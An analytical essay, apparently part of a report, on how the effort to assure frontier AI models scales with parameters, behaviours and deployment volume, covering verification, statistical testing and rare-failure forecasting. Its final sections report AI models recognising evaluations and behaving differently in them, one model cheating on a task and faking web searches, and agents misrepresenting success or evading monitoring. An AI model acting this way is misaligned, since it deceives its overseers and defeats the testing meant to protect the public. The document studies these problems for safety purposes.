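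Even a calculation as crude as SAVI's would, for AI, require knowing how much effort it took to assure two models of different sizes to the same level of confidence. The AI figures now available, such as the price of an audit or the share of computing power a company spends on safety, do not hold confidence constant, so they cannot be used to estimate an exponent for how effort grows with model size.

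## Whether assurance effort grows with the number of parameters

If certifying a parameter cost as much as certifying a line of code, then at $100 a line, certifying a frontier model with a trillion parameters would cost $100 trillion, which is close to the yearly output of the world economy. At the $1,000 a line that the Green Hills executive mentioned for Level A, it would cost ten times as much, and nobody could afford either amount.

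The calculation treats a parameter as equivalent to a line of code, but the cost of producing each shows that the equivalence is poor. If training a trillion-parameter model costs $500 million, as assumed, each parameter costs a twentieth of a cent to produce. Spending $100 per parameter on assurance would then cost 200,000 times as much as building the model, whereas in aviation assurance costs 6 to 10 times as much as building the software. Applying aviation's multiple instead of its price per line would give a bill of $3 billion to $5 billion, or at most half a cent per parameter. The two estimates draw on the same aviation experience but differ by a factor of at least 20,000. Choosing between them, or rejecting both, requires knowing what an assurer would do with a parameter.

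### Code, data and coverage

A bare-bones program for running a language model takes about a thousand lines of code, most of which multiply large tables of numbers. Commercial versions that serve many users at once are much longer, but certifying even a million lines at $1,000 each would cost $1 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford. Certification would show that the arithmetic is right but not how the model behaves, because identical code can run a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent and one that explains it.

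Aviation calls data that controls a program in this way a parameter data item, meaning a set of data that changes what software does without changing the program itself. Examples are a table of fuel-tank capacities and a switch for a feature that only some airlines buy. *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012) lists parameter data items among the new topics in DO-178C. Developers may verify the data separately from the program if they can verify all the behaviour that results from the data. They must also show that every element has the correct value.

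A model's parameters fit the definition, but they cannot meet those conditions. An engineer can look up the capacity of a fuel tank, but no requirement states that a certain parameter should be 0.0173, and if training had produced 0.0174 instead, probably nobody could tell the difference. The check that the file is intact and has the right format still applies. The effort for that check is proportional to the number of parameters, but it is trivial. A trillion parameters of two bytes each fill 2 terabytes, which a computer can read in about half an hour at a gigabyte per second.

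Structural coverage has a similar problem. If tests written from the requirements never reach some code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. In a language model, nearly every prompt runs the same instructions, so a single test can cover almost all of the code. A model could learn in training to write insecure programs whenever the prompt mentions a certain date. This behavior would use the same multiplications as everything else the model does, so the tests would leave no unexecuted code to reveal it.

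Researchers have tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that the tests push above a chosen threshold, and stricter criteria imitate MC/DC by requiring tests that show one neuron affecting another. Testers can compute these measures, and the work grows with the size of the network. But they have no requirements to compare the results with. If a neuron stays inactive, they can't tell whether the tests missed a function or the neuron does nothing useful, and if it becomes active, they still don't know whether the resulting behavior was intended. Covering neurons one at a time also provides little evidence about combinations, because even 300 neurons that are each on or off have 2^300 joint settings, or about 10^90.

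### Proving a rule for every input

Formal verification tries to cover all the combinations at once. An engineer chooses a set of inputs and a rule for the outputs, and a solver either proves that the rule holds for every input in the set or finds a counterexample. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied a solver of the same name to prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The 45 networks advise the aircraft whether and how to turn, and each has five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. One rule is that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

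The neurons in these networks use a function called ReLU, which passes on a positive number (the neuron is "on") and replaces a negative one with zero (the neuron is "off"). Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the rest is linear algebra and quick to solve. But *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes how the number of combinations to explore grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary, which let it handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. Even so, the original runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished.

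Most of the leading tools today start by computing bounds. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, x and y, each lie between −1 and 1. A network computes x + y and x − y and adds the results, so its output is 2x, which lies between −2 and 2. A tool that tracks only the range of each number computes a range of −2 to 2 for both intermediate results and −4 to 4 for their sum, twice the true width. Better tools track formulas along with the ranges and get the exact answer here. If the bounds are still too loose to settle a question, the tool splits a neuron into its two cases and computes bounds for each.

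These methods have made the old problems easy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions in the latest edition of the annual competition, within 116 seconds each. The rule held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 rules set for VGG-16. Each rule required an image's label to stay the same under small changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them.

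Parameter count predicts difficulty poorly, though. The competition's vision transformers, whose design resembles that of language models, have about 70,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 rules set for them. Another tool reported all 200 as proved, but it also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The people who set the transformer questions had removed the easy ones, which exaggerates the contrast with VGG-16. Even for a flight controller with 275 parameters, only two tools settled all 80 questions, and the next best settled nine.

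One benchmark comes close to a controlled test of size. Its creator ran α,β-CROWN on a standard and a wider version of the same image classifier, asking 10,000 questions about each and allowing 1,000 seconds per question. Widening the network raised the number of questions that ran out of time from 658 to 1,433 in one setting and from 236 to 401 in a second, but made almost no difference in a third (134 and 132). Larger networks do tend to be harder to verify, but training can cancel the effect. In the third setting, the training had prepared the networks for larger changes to the image. This assurance came with a loss of capability, as the networks labelled only 57 per cent of unaltered images correctly, while ordinary networks manage more than 95 per cent on the same images.

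A model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times the size of VGG-16, but memory alone might not prevent its verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 27 gigabytes to compute bounds for a network with one hidden layer and about a billion parameters. If memory grew in proportion to parameters, a trillion parameters would need about 25 terabytes, or some 300 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, far fewer than frontier companies have. This estimate is probably too low, because in thorough searches the data kept for each neuron took up more memory than the parameters did.

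Loose bounds are a worse problem. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used the cruder, range-only method for parts of a network, the error in the bounds was about 6 for a four-layer network and nearly 800 for a six-layer one. Frontier models can have a hundred layers or more.

Even with perfect bounds, someone would have to write the rule as ranges of numbers, and there is no obvious way to do that for "Do not help anyone build a bomb." The closest the competition comes to language is a set of 1,080 questions about medical advice and about whether a chatbot is human. A language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, but the tools checked only the small classifier that takes the list as input, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model itself. Two tools settled every question, and 662 of the answers were counterexamples.

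### What the complexity results show

Given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, deciding whether a rule-breaking input exists is NP-complete. That means a computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, and that every other problem with quickly checkable answers can be translated into this one. Proving that the rule always holds is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. These results are narrower than the claim, which some people make from complexity theory, that no amount of ingenuity will make verification practical. Language models mostly use smoother functions than ReLU, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin consider those at least as hard.

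Katz and colleagues proved the result by translating 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions. The competition includes 100 of these puzzles, translated into networks, with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them, so an NP-complete problem can have many easy cases.

An NP-complete problem has an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a power of the input's size if and only if P = NP, which is unknown. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) states the same condition for coNP-complete problems. Most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ, but that would not imply that verification takes exponential time. A running time of 2^√n, for instance, grows faster than any power of n but far more slowly than 2^n.

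Researchers who wanted a stronger conclusion used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, used it to argue that brute force is essentially the best possible method. Brute force takes time of roughly

n^(h × d)

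for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each. The exponent contains the depth and the number of inputs, and the number of parameters does not appear at all. For an ACAS Xu network the formula gives 50^(6 × 5), or about 10^51 steps, yet the tools in the competition needed less than two minutes. The formula describes the worst network of a given shape, and engineers do not train the worst network.

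In October 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI independently refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, and the company has a machine-checked proof. Lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis, including those of Froese and colleagues, therefore no longer show that verification must take exponential time. The NP-completeness result still holds because it never depended on the hypothesis.

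Verification has not become any faster as a result. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. If P and NP differ, no method will be fast for every network and every rule, but a company cannot learn from complexity theory how long its own network will take to verify.

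### Bounds on average error

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about how much worse a model could do on new data than on its training data. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied such bounds in 2020 as possible evidence for certifying neural networks in aircraft. One common form, for errors on a scale from 0 to 1, is

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((C × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

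Here C is the compressed model's size in bits, m is the number of independent training examples, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The number of parameters affects the guarantee only through its effect on C.

For a large model the bound can easily be useless. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each make C equal to 1.6 × 10^13. With a billion training documents, the square root comes to about 74, and since the error can never exceed 1, a guarantee that it is below 74 is empty. To bring the square root down to 0.1, someone would have to compress the 2-terabyte model to less than 4 megabytes. If each token (a word or piece of a word) could count as an example, and the training data contained 10 trillion of them, compressing the model to 36 gigabytes would be enough.

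The published bounds improved in a similar way. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first meaningful bounds for language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters, by drastically compressing the models. Larger models were more compressible and had better bounds, the reverse of what we would expect if assurance effort grew with the number of parameters. However, the compressed models wrote poor text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) found a way to treat each token as a data point even though tokens are not independent. Milder compression was then enough, and they obtained bounds for a model with 70 billion parameters that people actually used.

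So generalisation bounds scale well, but they limit only the average error in predicting text like the training text, which is the wrong guarantee for most safety purposes. An attacker's prompts are not typical of that text, and a model could help with a bioweapon in one conversation out of a million without noticeably changing its average error.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

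Understanding how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using very small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. If the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63, testing every list takes 64^4, or about 17 million, runs of the model. But if the model works by attending to the largest number and copying it, a proof can, in outline, check the attention for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers and the copying for each of the 64 numbers. It must then allow for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that better understanding gave shorter proofs and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

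The main obstacle to using the method on larger models is that real parameters deviate slightly from any simple explanation of them. A proof that covers the worst case must assume that all these deviations shift the output in the same direction. If there are 10,000 deviations and each can shift the output by 0.001, the proof has to allow for a total shift of 10. If their directions were random, the typical total would be 0.1. With a hundred times as many deviations, the allowance grows a hundredfold but the typical total only tenfold, so the larger the network, the more the allowance exceeds the typical shift. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case, which would take less effort but would no longer be proofs in the same sense.

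Their models had a single layer and lacked components that every frontier model has. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have since developed the method further, according to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which presents it as valuable mainly for grading explanations of networks. For a frontier model, finding the explanation would probably take the most effort. Nobody has one for a whole model, so nobody knows whether that effort grows with the number of parameters or with the number of distinct things the model has learned.

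### Methods that only run the model

Black-box methods feed a model inputs and examine its outputs. Their computing cost is the number of runs multiplied by the price of a run, and the number of parameters affects only the price. A model that uses all its parameters at once performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from such a model with a trillion parameters takes about 2 × 10^15 operations. On an accelerator that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, the answer costs about 0.4 cents, and a million answers cost about $4,000. A model ten times larger would raise that to about $40,000. Longer tasks cost more, but the cost of paying people to design the tests and read the results doesn't rise in proportion to the model's size.

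The number of runs an assurer needs depends on how rare failures are and how people use the model. That number becomes unmanageable if the assurer wants certainty about every possible prompt. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a black-box verifier with no further information must, in the worst case, query essentially every input, and that the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 prompts of ten tokens, whether the model has a million parameters or a trillion.

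Black-box methods become feasible by giving up some certainty. In the verification competition, the tool NNV offers a statistical mode that works better on large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. *BEAVER* (2025) is still rigorous but makes a narrower claim, examining every response whose probability is above a chosen tolerance. It handled language models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, up to 500 times the size of VGG-16.

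The probabilities of a model's possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so at most a million responses can each have a probability above one in a million. If responses are 100 tokens long, finding all the ones above that threshold takes at most 100 million single-token steps, whatever the size of the model. At the prices above, that costs about $400 per prompt for a trillion-parameter model. But a free-form answer of 100 tokens rarely has a probability as high as one in a million, so the responses that the verifier never examines may account for nearly all of the probability. The method therefore suits short or tightly constrained answers much better than open conversation.

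### Where parameters enter the cost

The methods can be compared by the largest network they have handled and by what drives their cost.

| Evidence | Largest network shown here | What the effort mainly grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the parameter file is intact | No limit in practice | Parameters, at negligible cost |
| Proof of a rule for a set of inputs | 138 million parameters | Neurons, depth and the range of inputs |
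| Bound on average error | 70 billion parameters | Compressed size relative to the training data |
| Proof from an explanation | One-layer transformers | Whatever the explanation leaves out |
| Search of likely responses | 70 billion parameters | Tolerance and length of response, times the price of a run |
| Sampled tests | No limit in practice | Number of tests, times the price of a run |

None of these methods has a fixed price per parameter close to $100. Effort is strictly proportional to the number of parameters in tasks such as checking a file or running a model, where each parameter adds a tiny fraction of a cent. Size makes methods such as formal verification much harder, but the effort also depends on the network's design and training and on the rule being verified, so no single exponent describes how it grows.

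The affordable methods give weaker evidence than a proof covering every input, which nobody can produce for a frontier model at any price. But aviation does not have such proofs either, so their absence does not support the $100 trillion figure. Under DO-178C, developers test and review software against its requirements. They could not do this for a frontier model because it lacks such requirements, which would be just as much of a problem if the model had a thousandth of the parameters.

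## Whether assurance effort grows with behaviours and with use

If the number of parameters doesn't determine the cost of assuring a frontier model, the cost might depend on the model's range of behaviours and its exposure. The range of behaviours is all the different things the model may do in the situations people put it in. Exposure is the number of occasions on which a deployed system could fail, such as flight hours or conversations. A model with a wider range of behaviours needs more kinds of test. Tests also have to be repeated more often as exposure grows, because a failure too rare to matter among a thousand users may happen every day among a billion.

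### Requirements and open-ended tasks

Under DO-178C, testers derive tests from a finite list of software requirements. Suppose an autopilot has 2,000 requirements and each needs five tests. Testing is complete once the testers have run all 10,000 tests and checked that these exercised the code. A new feature with 100 requirements adds 500 tests, plus some for its interactions with older features, so effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of requirements.

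The list is finite partly because engineers limit the conditions the system must handle. Bloomfield and Rushby note that nuclear engineers define a "design basis", the worst conditions a plant must cope with, and that trained operators run many critical systems. Engineers can also define limits within which a system stays safe, such as bounds on a reactor's pressure and temperature, and add a separate protection system to enforce them. The public is harder to plan for, because people adapt to a system and find uses for it that its designers never considered.

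For a general-purpose model, the main requirement is something like "help with whatever the user asks, without causing harm". Testers can't turn that into a finite set of tests without first deciding which situations to distinguish. Suppose an assurer sorts the model's work into 1,000 kinds of task and its users into 20 kinds, and the model may have any combination of ten tools, such as a web browser or access to a bank account. The tools allow 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, so there are about 20 million situations in all. At a cent per test, trying each one once would cost only about $200,000.

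The length of the model's action sequences is a bigger problem. An agent that picks one of ten tools at each of 20 steps can take 10^20 routes through a single task, and testing them all at a cent each would cost a million trillion dollars. Testing every route is unnecessary because most are pointless or equivalent to others, but someone has to decide which ones matter.

Software testers often save effort by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. In the example without the 20 steps, that would take at least 20,000 tests, one for each kind of task with each kind of user. The method works if failures depend on no more than two factors at a time and the testers know what the factors are. But a language model may respond to a date or a turn of phrase that nobody thought of as a factor.

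The effort therefore depends on both the model's range of behaviours and how finely the assurer divides up the model's work. The same model can need 20,000 tests or 20 million, depending on that division. Some additions also increase the effort much more than others. When every combination is counted, a 1,001st kind of task adds 0.1 per cent to the number of situations, while an eleventh tool doubles it.

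### Hazard lists, specifications and samples

One way AI companies avoid listing every situation is to start from the harms. A company that worries about ten hazards, such as help with biological weapons, can build ten sets of tests, however many tasks its model performs. But a hazard list can miss hazards its writers didn't foresee. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, a kind of deception that nobody had been tracking.

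A behaviour specification covers more situations, because its general principles are meant to apply even to those nobody has foreseen. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how well such principles work. From a list of more than 3,000 values that a model might express, they generated over 300,000 prompts that each set two values against each other, such as a company's profits and fairness to its customers. They gave the prompts to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values.

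The models disagreed significantly on more than 70,000 prompts. On the prompts where they disagreed most, frequent violations of OpenAI's own specification by its models were 5 to 13 times as common. Often the specification was at fault, because its principles contradicted each other or allowed several readings. Comparing models is an easy way to find such faults, since testers don't need to know the right answer, though it can't find a flaw that all twelve models share. Three thousand values form about 4.5 million pairs, so the study's 300,000 prompts could have covered at most about 7 per cent of them.

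Companies can also sample situations from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations that people had had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

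When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's older tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts. It predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4 it was no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model, and its worst forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues traced most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to remove.

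An assurer who samples conversations from real use does not need to list the model's behaviours. The effort then depends less on how many behaviours the model has than on how many conversations the assurer samples, and ruling out rarer failures requires more conversations.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row succeed is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run of successes so long that a system with failure rate p would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing it:

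e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that the testers see no failures. If they see one, they need about 4.7/p trials in total. If the developers change the system in response, the testers have to start again, because the earlier trials were of a different system.

Under the rule, a developer needs very few clean sessions to put a limit on the rate of a common failure. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 per cent. To show that a new agent did either of these less than 2 per cent of the time, a developer would need 150 clean sessions.

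Showing by testing that software meets aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. They also examined a shortcut in which several teams write the same program separately and the aircraft uses the output that most of the programs agree on. If the programs failed independently, the group could meet the target even if each program were fairly unreliable. But experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and proving that they fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole group.

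Computing has become much cheaper since 1993. A million simulated copies could log 3 billion hours in 125 days. At five cents an hour, they would cost $150 million, which an airliner's developer could afford. But the simulator would still have to reproduce real flying, including its rarest conditions, accurately enough to support a claim of no more than one failure in a billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record says about the future. If an observer starts with no view about the failure rate, and a system has worked for t hours without failing, the chance that it works for another s hours is

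t / (t + s)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, it must already have completed a billion. Anyone who is confident after less testing must be relying on other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the usual kinds, such as a good development process or a record with similar products, were strong enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

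The problem is milder for self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study (Kalra and Paddock 2016), compares them with the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating their actual death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so developers could demonstrate acceptable rates for those much sooner.

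### The rule applied to a chatbot

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Assuming each has ten conversations a week, the company handles 624 billion conversations a year. If society will accept at most one catastrophic failure a year from this system, the failure rate must be no higher than 1 in 624 billion. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes about 1.9 trillion trials without a failure, which is as many conversations as the company's users have in three years. At one cent per trial, including grading, the trials would cost about $19 billion.

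| Failure rate to demonstrate, per conversation | Clean trials | Cost at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $30 million |
| 1.6 in a trillion | 1.9 trillion | $19 billion |

The cost of testing depends on how an authority states the target. If it allows a fixed number of failures a year, the number of trials is three times the yearly number of conversations. Testing then costs three times as much as a year of answering users, whether the company has a million users or a billion, and the company has to pay again for each new model. If the authority instead sets a rate per conversation, as aviation does per flight hour, the cost stays the same as the service grows. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion conversations would cost $30 million, but at OpenAI's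 scale a model that only just met that target would have 624 catastrophic failures a year.

The $19 billion would be enough only if the trials resembled real conversations, the graders caught every failure, and each catastrophe arose within a single conversation. If the graders miss half the failures, the testers need twice as many trials. A patient attacker may also spread a project over hundreds of conversations that each look harmless. The target is lenient too, because a system that averages one catastrophe a year has a 63 per cent chance of at least one in any given year. Testing to a target of an average of one per century would take a hundred times as many trials and cost $1.9 trillion.

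A second safeguard would make the target far cheaper to demonstrate if it failed independently of the first. If a model and a separate filter each let through about one catastrophic failure in 800,000 conversations, both would then fail in about 1.6 conversations per trillion. Demonstrating each rate takes 2.4 million trials, so testing both costs less than $50,000. But Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, since a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter, and attackers look for requests that get past both.

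A company that runs a million trials without a failure can claim only that its failure rate is below 3 in a million. At 624 billion conversations a year, that rate would still allow almost 1.9 million failures a year. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of catching it is about 10 per cent.

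### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Ordinary tests record only whether a reply was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces a harmful reply, even if none has appeared. The highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts rises in a regular way as the set grows, so testers can measure the trend on small sets and extrapolate to larger ones.

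In their model, the negative logarithm of the highest probability of a harmful reply to any one prompt falls as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has one chance in 10^8 of producing a harmful reply, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has one in 10^4. The exponent of 10 has halved, so it should halve again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The most dangerous of 10,000 prompts should produce a harmful reply one time in 100, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about one time in ten. A tester who stopped at 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no harmful replies.

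Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, the share was 72 per cent, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

If forecasts hold at a thousand times the size of the test set, a company could forecast a model's behaviour over a year of OpenAI's traffic by testing about 624 million prompts, for roughly $6 million instead of $19 billion. But in the tests on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues checked the method only up to 90,000 prompts, and a year of OpenAI's traffic is almost 7 million times that. The forecast also relies on only the ten highest values in the test set. If a model misbehaves only when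 a prompt contains a certain password, and no test prompt does, those ten values can't be used to predict the misbehaviour.

The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. This is the most doubtful assumption, because one user can post a trick online and thousands of people may be using it the next day. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts push twelve language models into severe overuse of computing resources, and finds that the rate varies substantially with the distribution of prompts as well as with the model, so a rare-failure rate depends partly on how people use the model.

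Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to measure the risk of a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a form of importance sampling, in which testers sample from an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful replies more often, then correct for how much more likely that version is to produce each reply. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model would most likely contain no harmful reply. The method doesn't predict which prompts people will write.

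### Evidence from outside the tests

Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives such poor odds because it assumes that the observer knows nothing beforehand. Conservative Bayesian methods allow the observer to use other evidence without having to describe it in much detail. In the version that Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) present in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, the observer states only a probability θ that the software is perfect, in Rushby's sense that it will never suffer a safety failure. The calculation assumes the worst about everything else. After n clean trials, the chance of another s clean trials is at least

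the minimum over q of [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+s)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n]

where q is the failure rate the software would have if it were imperfect. A very high q would have caused failures in the tests already, and a very low q would cause few in future, so the worst case lies in between.

If the observer is 90 per cent confident of perfection (θ = 0.9), a clean test run of any length gives at least a 97 per cent chance that an equally long future run will also be clean. Without prior evidence, the chance is 50 per cent. For a future run ten times as long as the tests, the figures are 93 and 9 per cent respectively. A year of OpenAI's traffic is hundreds of thousands of times as long as a million tests. For a future run that long, the guaranteed chance falls to almost exactly the initial 90 per cent, so the tests add almost nothing and the confidence comes from whatever justified θ.

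For airborne software, the reviews and traces required by DO-178C are meant to justify θ. Nobody could seriously claim that a frontier model will never misbehave, and with θ at zero the formula guarantees nothing. But a narrower claim may be defensible. If a model lacks the knowledge to design a working pathogen, it can't provide a design however often people ask, and collecting evidence of that inability takes the same effort for a thousand users as for a billion. Narrowing the intended use can make such claims easier to support. The argument weakens as models become more capable, and it is hardest to make for the models that cause the most concern.

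### Testing where failure is likeliest

Most conversations with a chatbot are about things like recipes, homework or holiday plans, and testing a trillion of them for help with bioweapons would be a waste. If only one conversation in a thousand concerned a subject on which a catastrophic failure is possible, OpenAI would have 624 million risky conversations a year. The tolerable rate of catastrophic failure among them would be 1.6 in a billion, and 1.9 billion trials would be enough. The cost of testing would fall from $19 billion to $19 million.

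Williams and colleagues suggest something similar for future simulations. Testers would sample more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then weight the results to correct for it. This is probably the most promising way to make the numbers manageable, but testers must know which conversations are risky. If the program that sorts conversations overlooks one risky conversation in a hundred, about 6 million a year fall outside the tests. The company would need some other reason to believe that these are safe, because showing it by random sampling would take as much testing as before.

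Red-teaming also concentrates on likely failures, but it rarely produces a failure rate. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists without showing how often users will run into it. Ten thousand failed attacks are reassuring about attackers with the same skill and methods, but much less so about more skilled ones.

### When models recognise tests

All these methods depend on a system behaving the same way in a test as in use. In 2015 the American environmental regulator revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected a laboratory emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have exposed this, because the cars would have passed them too.

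Language models can often detect when they are being tested without anyone programming them to, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work, it labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the traditional evaluations as evaluations, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to only 5.4 per cent of real conversations.

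Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour, and when it does, the direction varies. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study for OpenAI, compared how six models acted when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six were less likely to behave well in the evaluations than in comparable real work. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The gaps between evaluations and real work were largest in the models that most often guessed the evaluation's purpose wrongly.

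For these models the tests were too pessimistic, which is the safer kind of error. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the opposite for an Anthropic model. On a task designed to tempt it into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent with a sentence in the prompt identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, together with OpenAI's study it suggests that nobody can apply a standard correction to test results, because the next model's results may err in the opposite direction.

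Companies don't always measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, either. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32–36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card gives little or no indication of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

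Test recognition can severely weaken the rule of three. Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Only one trial in a hundred then provides any evidence about real use, so the number of trials needed rises from 1.9 trillion to 190 trillion, and the cost rises to $1.9 trillion. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. Forecasts of rare behaviour fail in the same way, because they extend a trend measured while the model was behaving well for the test. In the Bayesian calculation, the clean trials lose their value, leaving only prior evidence that doesn't come from the same kind of test.

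Realistic tests are harder for models to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as in real use. But OpenAI's own comparison of simulation with traditional evaluations presents simulation as representative only of risks above a certain frequency. It leaves very rare behaviours to traditional evaluations, which models recognise more easily. A test for a rare catastrophe has to include an opportunity to cause one, and an opportunity as unusual as access to an unsecured bioweapons laboratory may reveal that it is a test.

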